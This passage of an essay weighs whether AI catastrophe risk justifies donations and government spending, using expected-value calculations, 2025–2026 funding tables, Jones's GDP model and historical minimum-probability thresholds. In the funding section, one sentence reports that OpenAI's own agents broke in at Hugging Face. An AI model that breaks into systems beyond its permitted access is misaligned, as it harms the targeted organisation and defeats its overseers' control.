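The difference-making probability is the baseline risk multiplied by the share of that risk that the action removes. Suppose there is a 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) chance that the stranger is able and willing to control the coin. The probability that your wallet saves everyone from hell is then 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If hell were otherwise certain, that probability would only double. The difference-making probability can't exceed the baseline risk, since nobody can prevent a catastrophe that was not going to happen, but it can be far lower. A very low baseline risk therefore makes a cause a long shot, but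 a cause can also be a long shot when the baseline risk is high.

One reader replied that people who cite a high baseline risk are usually answering the narrower complaint that the whole danger is fanciful, and are usually discussing what a country or the world should do. The reader thought such people could assume that a large collective effort would make a substantial difference. The post's author agreed about governments, but thought it too doubtful to assume, without saying so, that a high risk gives each individual a good chance of preventing it. The 10 percent estimate in the essay defending concern about AI risk, and Yudkowsky's insistence on at least 5 percent, are therefore stronger arguments for government action than for individual donations.

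The post does not conclude that AI work is a mugging, because its author thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough. The outcome is still open, and almost anyone is within about four degrees of separation of presidents and the heads of AI companies. But a short chain of acquaintances does not give a probability. Suppose an argument has to pass through four people to reach a president, each has a 1 in 10 chance of passing it on persuasively, and a persuaded president has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. The individual's chance of averting it this way is then 1 in 10 million. If each person's chance of passing the argument on is only 1 in 100, it is 1 in 100 billion. Both are far better odds than the stranger's, as the post claims, but they differ by a factor of 10,000.

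Another reader asked how high the probability would have to be before someone should devote a career to the problem, instead of just taking easy precautions such as wearing a seat belt. People accept very small chances of a benefit when the effort is trivial. Others compared AI work with voting and cancer research, but some readers found the comparisons weak. A vote that does not decide an election still changes the totals, which politicians notice, and a cancer researcher at a leading institution has a decent chance of contributing to one of the field's several useful advances each year.

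### What $10,000 buys

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) calculates how likely Shivani, an imaginary donor with $10,000, is to make a difference. For AI, Kosonen uses assumptions from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 percent or more over the next 100 years, and intended this figure to be very conservative. They also thought it plausible that spending $1 billion on safety would reduce this risk by at least 1 percent in relative terms.

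Spending the whole $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Shivani's $10,000 is 1/100,000 of that sum, so if each dollar reduces the risk equally, her donation reduces it by 1 in 10 billion.

If the baseline risk is 10 percent, the billion dollars reduces it by 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, and Shivani's share of that reduction is 1 in 100 million. The low estimate of the chance of casting the decisive vote among 10 million voters was 1 in 10 million. To match that chance, a donor would need to give $10 million if the baseline risk is 0.1 percent, or $100,000 if it is 10 percent.

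The calculation depends as much on the 1 percent reduction as on the baseline risk, and the reduction is an estimate based on judgment. If $1 billion reduced a 10 percent risk by only 0.01 percent in relative terms, the donation would achieve no more than in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious case. The two numbers may also be connected, since people who think catastrophe is nearly certain often believe this because they think the problem is very hard to solve.

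One way to allow for this is to suppose that $1 billion lowers the odds of catastrophe by 1 percent. The odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The probability then falls by about 0.01 × p × (1 − p), where p is the baseline risk. The fall is 1 in 100,000 for a baseline of 0.1 percent, about 1 in 1,100 for 10 percent and 1 in 400 for 50 percent. For Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent, it is 1 in 100,000 again. On this model, a donor who is almost sure that AI will destroy humanity has no better chance of preventing it than one who thinks the risk is remote.

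Kosonen makes the same calculation for asteroids and pandemics. In her example, $10,000 given to a malaria charity saves 2.5 lives, at a little over $4,000 per life. The last column gives the expected number of future people needed for Shivani's donation to save as many lives.

| Cause | Extinction risk, next 100 years | Assumed effect of spending | Reduction from $10,000 | Future people needed |
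|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 15 billion | $1.2 billion cuts the risk by 5% | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 22,000 | $250 billion cuts the risk by 1% | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| AI safety | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion cuts the risk by 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |

On these estimates, the same spending reduces the risk from AI about 5,000 times as much as the risk from pandemics, but the difference in baseline risk explains only a factor of 22. The rest comes from the assumption that removing 1 percent of the pandemic risk costs 250 times as much as removing 1 percent of the AI risk. The pandemic baseline is very uncertain, with estimates between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. Even at 1 in 50, $10,000 would reduce the pandemic risk by 1 in 125 billion, still much less than the same amount would reduce the AI risk.

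Asteroids show how a low baseline risk limits what money can do. A dollar spent on detecting asteroids removes about four times as large a share of asteroid risk as a dollar spent on AI safety removes of AI risk, but it prevents millions of times less risk because so little asteroid risk remains. NASA's earlier survey of nearby asteroids reduced extinction risk by at least 1 in 2,000 trillion per $100, or 1 in 20 trillion per $10,000. That is a larger reduction than the pandemic figure and more than 1,500 times what the same money would achieve now that astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids.

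If 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, humanity would have to last about 600 million years in expectation for asteroid detection to match the malaria charity. For pandemic prevention, the figure is about 900,000 years. For AI safety, it is only 265 years, even with a baseline risk of 0.1 percent.

With a baseline of 10 percent, the number of people who must be at stake for a donation to AI safety to match one to the malaria charity drops from 25 billion to 250 million, far fewer than are alive today. A donation that reduced the risk of everyone's death by 1 in 100 million would save 80 of the present eight billion people in expectation, compared with 2.5 for the malaria charity. On these assumptions, the case for AI work does not need to count future people, which answers Evans's objection that it depends on billions of imaginary ones. It does require that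 the catastrophe kill people and not just disempower them, and that the donor be willing to act on a 1 in 100 million chance.

### One donor, a foundation or everyone together

Kosonen considers two arguments for ignoring existential risks. The first, the Low Risks Argument, is that the catastrophes are too improbable to matter. She rejects it because a 1 in 10 chance of an AI catastrophe, or even 1 in 1,000, is above any reasonable threshold for ignoring a risk. The second, the No Difference Argument, is that a donor's chance of affecting whether a catastrophe happens is too small to matter. Surveys of AI researchers help to answer only the Low Risks Argument.

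The No Difference Argument considers three possible outcomes of Shivani's donation to AI safety. With a probability of about 0.001, AI causes a catastrophe whether she donates or not. With a probability of about 0.999, it causes none in either case. There is also a 1 in 10 billion chance that the catastrophe happens only if she doesn't donate. If she ignores chances that small, donating makes no difference in the remaining cases, so it counts as no better than doing nothing. The malaria charity, which Kosonen treats as certain to save lives, is then clearly the better choice. If the baseline risk were 10 percent, the chance that her donation prevents a catastrophe would be 1 in 100 million, and someone who ignored that too would make the same decision.

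Kosonen does not think this defeats the case for protecting the far future. One of her objections is that the result depends on how one divides the possibilities, since an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways. She also notes that the probability depends on who is acting. Some people could have a real effect through direct work or very large donations, and a large enough group might well make a difference together.

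The table shows the probability that each of several budgets would prevent a catastrophe, assuming that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the baseline risk and that smaller sums remove proportionally less.

| Amount spent | Baseline risk 0.1% | Baseline risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
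| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Someone who maximises expected value does not need to choose a row, because the good done per dollar is the same in all of them. The choice matters only to a funder who ignores probabilities below some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 1 in 100,000 and the baseline risk is 10 percent. The rule would then allow a foundation to spend $100 million on AI safety, but would not allow 10,000 donors to give $10,000 each for the same work.

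This can leave a group of donors with a result that each of them considers worse, a conflict Kosonen calls an each-we dilemma. Suppose there are 100,000 donors like Shivani, the baseline risk is 0.1 percent, and the future holds 12 trillion people in expectation, which is Kosonen's figure if humanity lasts another 87,000 years. If every donor ignores their 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and gives to the malaria charity, together they save 250,000 lives. If they all give to AI safety, they reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is worth 120 million lives in expectation. If a single person held all the money, none of them would object to that person acting on the 1 in 100,000 chance.

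A commenter on the coin story used similar reasoning to distinguish AI work from muggings. If a great many actions, each with a tiny chance of success, were together certain to bring about heaven, it would be foolish for everyone to refuse because each contribution was unlikely to succeed. In the original story, however, more payments don't improve the odds. If the stranger is lying, he is lying to everyone who pays him, so a million wallets leave the chance of success at about 1 in a quadrillion. Even if he claimed to need a million wallets, with each contributing a small part, the chance that the whole group would succeed would be just as low.

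Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars therefore differs from the stranger's offer when we consider the whole effort, even if not every dollar succeeds independently. The 1 percent reduction might be a 10 percent chance that a line of research removes a tenth of the risk and a 90 percent chance that all the money is wasted. With a baseline risk of 10 percent, the whole program still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe.

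The collective view has its own difficulties. Someone has to decide who belongs to the group, and Shivani does not control the other 99,999 donors. If none of them gives, the chance of preventing a catastrophe is only her 1 in 10 billion. If they have all given already, their combined effect is a poor guide to what another $10,000 would add. The collective view also still needs a minimum probability. On Kosonen's figures, the full $1.2 billion for asteroid detection would reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion. A funder could call that too small even for the whole group, but would have to explain why 1 in 100,000 is large enough.

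The natural probability to use in a practical decision is the chance that the available choice will prevent a catastrophe. A government should estimate the effect of its policy, a foundation the effect of its grant, and Shivani the effect of her $10,000. She can take other people's contributions into account, because useful work already under way may make her money more effective, but she can't count their share of the result as her own.

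### Work that makes things worse

In the argument so far, every donation has either reduced the risk or done nothing, as in the coin story, where the stranger might be lying but never makes tails more likely. One reader of the post thought the comparison with AI failed here. Many people in the field believe that some respected projects increase the risk of catastrophe, though they disagree about which ones. For example, safety research might make AI systems easier to sell and so speed up the development of dangerous ones. The post's author agreed that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of preventing one.

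The figure that matters is then the probability of preventing a catastrophe minus the probability of causing one. Suppose $1 billion has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by 2 percent of its current level, a 10 percent chance of raising it by 2 percent, and otherwise no effect. The expected cut is 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1 percent, which is Greaves and MacAskill's figure. If a failure instead raised the risk by 12 percent, the expected effect would be zero, even though the work would still be six times as likely to help as to harm. If a failure raised the risk by more than 12 percent, the spending would make a catastrophe more likely.

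A high baseline risk helps the defenders more here than it did against the stranger. Spending can never remove more risk than exists, but it can add a danger unrelated to the old one. A failure that raises the risk by 12 percent of its baseline adds 0.012 percentage points if the baseline is 0.1 percent and 1.2 points if it is 10 percent. But a mistake that adds a fixed amount, say a tenth of a percentage point, would make the spending harmful on the cautious estimate of 0.1 percent and hardly affect its value on the estimate of 10 percent.

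With the baseline still at 0.1 percent, Shivani's 1 in 10 billion is a 1.2 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe minus a 0.2 in 10 billion chance of causing one. If the chance of causing one is more than six times her estimate, her donation does more harm than good in expectation. She could not detect such an error by watching what happens, because both effects are too small to observe. She would have to judge whether the particular work she pays for is likely to help, and people who agree that the baseline risk is high often disagree about that.

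## Whether AI risk is underfunded

Judging whether AI risk is underfunded requires knowing how much money the work receives now and how much the next dollar would have to achieve to beat its best alternative use. Funding has grown so quickly that descriptions from 2024 are already out of date.

### What funders spend now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant applicants and grantmakers, lists eleven philanthropic funders and tries to count only their spending on AI safety. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

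| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million |

These are best guesses, and some of the money is counted twice because large funders give to smaller ones that make their own grants. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it has published. The 2026 figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, assumes it will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million is a guess at AI's share.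 That share also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so a stricter count would be lower. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the recipients by what they do and attributed 86 percent of $34 million, or about $29 million, to AI.

Public spending is harder to total, partly because it is often part of larger budgets for science or security. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation, which is small compared with the philanthropic total.

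AI companies may spend more on safety research than philanthropic funders do, but they publish little about their spending. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for safety research. The company has said that safety took 6 percent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. If a company spent $5 billion a year on such computing, 6 percent would be $300 million, more than any philanthropic funder except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. But some of the work a company counts as safety research may mainly make its products more reliable.

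Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic has listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity at $112 billion. Earlier in 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Because the pledge is in equity, its value could also fall quickly.

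Little of this money has a fixed purpose. Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund with 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use and that much of its AI safety research will stay inside the company. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum post modeling the inflow, estimates $6.84 billion a year for AI safety on a strict definition. That estimate depends on only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In the model's central case, the money donors can use does not jump until 2028.

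"Neglected" describes the whole field less well than it did in 2015. Expected total funding for 2026 is more than three times that for 2025, so if returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does less than a third as much good as it did a year earlier. It does about a ninth as much good as in the earlier one-dollar example, which assumed funding of $200 million a year.

Some kinds of work still have few funders. Anthropic has said its fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, and some people in the field think technical research now has plenty of money but advocacy groups do not. The problem for independent checks on AI companies is that, as more of their funding comes from AI wealth, it depends more on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. The Next Web points out that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate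 its own agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

### The break-even probability

A cause that receives $1.8 billion a year may still be underfunded, and one that receives a single dollar may deserve nothing. To test the claim, let C be a sum of money, r the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that it buys, N the number of lives at stake, and k the cost of saving a life elsewhere. Spent elsewhere, the money would save C/k lives. Spent on the catastrophe, it saves r × N lives in expectation, so it is better spent there if

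r > C / (k × N)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. A donor can take k from the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose recommended programmes offer some of the best-supported ways to save lives cheaply. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) puts the cost per life saved between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets. At $5,000 per life, a billion dollars saves 200,000 lives. To match that, a billion dollars spent on AI risk must reduce the probability that all 8 billion people alive today die by at least 200,000 / 8 billion, or 1 in 40,000. A single dollar must reduce it by at least 1 in 40 trillion.

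On the cautious estimate that Kosonen took from Greaves and MacAskill, $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. That would save 80,000 of the people now alive in expectation, and the health charities would save 2.5 times as many with the same money. But if $1 billion removes 1 percent of a 5 percent risk, it reduces the risk by 1 in 2,000 and saves 4 million lives in expectation, 20 times as many as the health charities would. Neither calculation includes future generations.

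Several adjustments would increase the risk reduction a donor should require. If a 5 percent risk is split evenly between everyone's death and permanent disempowerment, the margin drops from 20 to 10. Malaria charities also mostly save young children. If a child saved gains 60 years and the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 40, a donor who counts years instead of lives should require a reduction 1.5 times as large.

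However, the new AI wealth may reduce how much AI safety funding must achieve to match its best alternatives. Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, a Slovenian report on the coming donations, says the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as donors use up the cheapest opportunities. At $15,000 per life, $1 billion needs to reduce the risk by only 1 in 120,000, and even the cautious estimate meets that threshold. The new money can also make AI safety less neglected.

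A donor also has to distinguish the average effect of all spending from the effect of the next dollar. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a malaria net programme saves lives at an average cost of about $6,700 each, but once the worst-affected areas have nets, saving another life costs $8,000.

The same distinction applies to AI risk. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, the baseline risk is p, and doubling this year's spending would remove a fraction d of that risk. If current spending is x, the next dollar reduces the risk by p × d / (x × ln 2). Setting this equal to 1 in 40 trillion gives the level of spending at which another dollar does as much good as it would at the health charities:

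x = p × d × $40 trillion / ln 2

| Baseline risk | Share of the risk removed by doubling spending | Annual spending at which AI risk stops being underfunded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | $580 million |
| 1% | 1% | $5.8 billion |
| 5% | 0.1% | $2.9 billion |
| 5% | 1% | $29 billion |
| 10% | 1% | $58 billion |

The first row implies that philanthropic spending was about right in 2025 and will be three times too high in 2026. A donor who accepts that row and counts only present lives should now give to malaria charities. The fourth row implies that spending could rise to 16 times its expected 2026 level before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Spending by companies and governments would account for some of that increase if it buys the same kind of work.

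### What a government should pay

A government usually judges a safety measure by whether it saves its own citizens at a price it already accepts for other measures, not by comparing it with malaria nets in other countries. Shulman and Thornley apply this test to the United States, where the Department of Transportation values saving one life at $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies derive such figures from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death.

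Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 180,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. If it arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, it is still worth $646 billion. Counting only Americans who are already alive lowers this to $517 billion. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the US Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than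 20 times the costs.

If a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000 is worth $646 billion to the government, then spending $1 billion breaks even when it reduces the risk by about 1 in 650,000. This threshold is 16 times lower than the donor's because the government values each life at 1,400 times what a health charity needs to save one. That more than offsets the fact that the government discounts the benefit and counts only about a twenty-fourth of the world's people.

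At the cautious estimate of 1 in 100,000, funding AI risk therefore fails the donor's test but passes the government's by a factor of more than six. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the funding saves a life worldwide for every $12,500, which is more than the donor's benchmark of $5,000. If it would kill 5 in 9 people, as Shulman and Thornley assume, the funding saves an American life for every $545,000, well below the government's benchmark of $7 million. The same evidence can therefore imply that the US government spends too little on AI risk and that philanthropists spend too much.

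Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations for a political reason. An argument from the enormous value of the long-term future would also require extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it would have people pay little more than their own safety is worth to them.

However, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, so the package does not directly test the case for spending on AI. Pandemic measures take up most of the rest, and Shulman and Thornley think these would be worth funding even if they only prevented pandemics as bad as COVID-19. To be worth funding on its own, the $10 billion for AI would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of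 a 10 percent risk from AI over a century, or about 1 percent per decade if the risk is constant. On that estimate, the money would have to remove about 0.15 percent of the decade's risk.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a more general estimate. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

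In the model, a representative person divides income y between consumption and x, the amount spent on reducing the risk. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u is the utility of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of life if the person survives, and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival. Jones rearranges this condition into

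s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income to spend, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Dividing a value of $10 million per life by annual consumption of $56,000 per person gives a v of about 180. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

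For the full results, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each further dollar removes less. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent.

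| Change from the baseline case | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

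Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, optimal spending was zero in only 13 percent of runs.

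The recommended shares look too large by the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year comes to about $88,000 per person over ten years. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 draft measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values life in single years of consumption.

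If both use the same units, even the first dollar in the baseline case buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The recommendation returns to 15.8 percent if the risk over the decade is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The simple formula's result falls from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, which is still about $50 billion for the United States. The corrected arithmetic therefore supports large spending if the risk is high or the first dollars are effective, but not in most of the cases Jones considers.

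*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) used the original results to claim that funding falls short by a factor of more than 1,000. The post put the right level of spending for the United States at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. That is 160 to 840 times what philanthropists expect to spend in 2026, whereas $50 billion is about 28 times their expected spending.

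Jones is also far more pessimistic than Greaves and MacAskill about how far spending can reduce the risk. In his baseline case, the first $1 billion reduces it by about 1 in 8 million. If $1 billion removed 1 percent of the same 1 percent risk, as Greaves and MacAskill thought plausible, the reduction would be 1 in 10,000, about 800 times as large. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari called Jones's paper "admirably bold" and pointed to huge uncertainty about its parameters. But he did not think a lack of data was a reason to abandon an important problem.

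### Whether more money buys less risk

Nobody has measured how much each dollar spent reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a vast number of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the claim is a judgment about the package, not independent evidence that it works.

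Cost-effectiveness estimates can be badly wrong even when researchers have much more evidence than they do for AI risk. GiveWell (2017) describes how in 2011 it found errors in a published estimate for a health intervention that put it off by a factor of about 100. GiveWell does not take its own estimates literally, and also considers an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence. AI safety has no record of catastrophes prevented. If the assumption that $1 billion removes 1 percent of a 5 percent risk is too optimistic by a factor of 100, spending that seemed 20 times as cost-effective as the health charities is only a fifth as cost-effective.

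Extra money may also be hard to use. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", KSL reports. Critics of existing AI safety funders complain that they decide slowly and rely on personal networks in a few cities. More money cannot immediately increase the number of experienced researchers, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for skilled people and computing power.

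A small donor has a further reason for doubt, because a donation may only free a larger funder's money for something else. GiveWell explains that when someone gives $50 to a charity GiveWell was going to fund anyway, it can move $50 of its own money to the next charity on its list. The same can happen in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the philanthropic money in 2026. A donation to a project it would have supported anyway pays, in effect, for whatever it funds next. If that is a weaker AI project, the donor should judge the donation by that project instead.

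The strongest reply to these doubts is that a small reduction in risk can justify the funding when the baseline risk is high. If the risk is 10 percent, $1 billion passes the donor's test by reducing it by one part in 4,000. A critic who accepts the 10 percent figure has to believe that the money would achieve less than that. This is reasonable for someone who thinks that the outcome depends on a few companies and governments that outside research will not influence, or that safety work speeds up the development of dangerous systems. But it is harder to believe this about every project in the field.

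### The pint of ale without future people

Counting only people alive today also weakens Pascal's muggings, because the mugger can then threaten at most 8 billion deaths. At $5,000 per life, preventing them is worth $40 trillion, so someone who gives his story a probability of q should pay at most q × $40 trillion. In Bostrom's version, Pascal gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so he should pay at most 0.4 cents.

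Balfour's Pascal, who gave the story about the brewery and the vaccine a probability of 1 in a quadrillion, should pay up to 4 cents, so he can keep his £2 and go without the ale. If he thought the story was 100 times more likely, at 1 in 10 trillion, his limit would be $4, which is enough to buy the pint. Few people could say which of those two probabilities a story told in a pub deserves. Pascal gave the plague alone a probability of 1 in a billion, and at that probability he should be willing to pay $40,000 to prevent it.

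More of these stories pass the government's test, because the government values each life so highly. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, a 1 in 10 trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth about $65 to the United States, 16 times the donor's limit.

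## Where minimum probabilities have been set

Anyone who finds these sums absurd can ignore every probability below some minimum. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed minimums for three centuries, ranging from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2 quadrillion. Some of these figures were originally the chance that a disaster happens, and others the chance that a bet pays off. The difference matters for AI because the chance of disaster is high, while the chance that a single donor's bet pays off is very low.

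### Bernoulli's 1 in 32

Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, first proposed a minimum probability in letters about what philosophers now call the St. Petersburg game. The letters appear in English in Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In the simplest version of the game, someone tosses a penny until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if the first head comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds half a coin to the expected value (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4 and so on), and there is no last toss, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought that no person of good sense would pay even 20 coins to play.

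In February 1714 he concluded that "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected", even when they promise a great deal. He suspected that this also applied to lotteries with one or two very large prizes, so that a ticket would be worth less than its share of the prize money.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, preferred to limit the value of the prizes. He supposed that winnings above about 17 million coins would give him no further pleasure, which made the game worth 13 coins. Bernoulli disagreed, replying in 1728 that people refused to play because they regarded the big win as impossible and the loss as certain.

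Bernoulli thought it "impossible to determine" how small a probability has to be before it counts as nothing, since there is no more reason to ignore 1 in 100 than 1 in 99. But he showed how to infer a limit from a person's behaviour. Someone who will not pay 20 coins to play must think it impossible to win more than 20. The prizes above 20 are 32, 64, 128 and so on, and the chance of winning any of them is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. This person therefore treats 1 in 32 as zero. The 16-coin prize also has a 1 in 32 chance, so it is ignored too. That leaves the prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins, and the game is worth 2 coins.

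He was not sure of the reasoning. In a letter of 1732 he kept the prize of 16 coins, whose probability is exactly 1 in 32, and arrived at 2½. The method also takes the player's reluctance as given, so it cannot show whether that reluctance is reasonable. Cramer complained that he could ask himself how much money would satisfy him, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

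Bernoulli's figure is the chance that a stake wins something. For a donor, the nearest equivalent is the difference-making probability.

### Buffon, Condorcet and the risk of dying today

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon based his minimum probability on a risk that people already ignore. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (2010), Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca's translation of his 1777 essay, explains that he distinguished physical certainty from moral certainty, which was weaker but good enough to act on. The sun's return each morning was physically certain. He put the odds of it failing to return at 1 to 2 raised to the power of 2,189,999, the number of days after the first in 6,000 years, which was then the accepted age of the earth. For moral certainty, he set the remaining doubt at 1 in 10,000. According to his mortality tables, this was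 the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a given day, and such men do not worry about it.

Buffon also used the figure to explain the St. Petersburg game. If the player ignores every prize with a probability below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count and the game is worth 6½ coins. A child who played 2,048 games for Buffon won an average of 4.91 coins per game.

The historian Edward Gibbon accepted Buffon's observation but not his conclusion. He wrote in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796) that people are calm about the chance of dying today because they do not think about it. He imagined a public lottery with 10,000 tickets to choose someone for immediate death, and asked whether a person with a ticket would be "perfectly easy". Few people would be, though the risk is the same as in Buffon's example. A 56-year-old also has no simple way to remove today's risk of death,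 so his calm does not show that he would refuse an easy precaution.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician of the next generation, chose 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen, he took the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody would worry about. Of all the historical figures, this comes closest to measuring a change in risk, which is what a donation buys. But people cannot choose to avoid ageing ten years, so the figure does not show what they would give up to reduce a risk by that amount.

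The old treatise *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* mentions both attempts and calls any such fraction "arbitrary". It concedes that each person might find it useful to learn what risk their own temperament lets them disregard.

Both figures also refer to a single day, while estimates of AI risk usually cover a century or have no deadline. A 10 percent risk over a century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 350,000 per day, which is below both minimums, although the risk for the century is far above them. Condorcet's daily risk of 1 in 144,768 adds up to about 22 percent over a century, and Buffon's 1 in 10,000 to about 97 percent. A government that ignored every danger below Condorcet's daily figure could therefore ignore a one in five chance of losing its whole population within a century. A minimum probability needs a stated period, and neither Buffon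 nor Condorcet had a reason to choose a long one.

*Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) reports an experiment that varied how long the game could last and found some evidence that people neglect improbable events, as Bernoulli thought. Gibbon's objection applies here too, because evidence that people ignore small chances doesn't show that they should.

### Monton's 50 tails and Smith's permission

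The philosopher Bradley Monton revived Bernoulli's idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that maximising expected utility can leave people, with high probability, poor and close to death for no good reason. He concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities attached to them.

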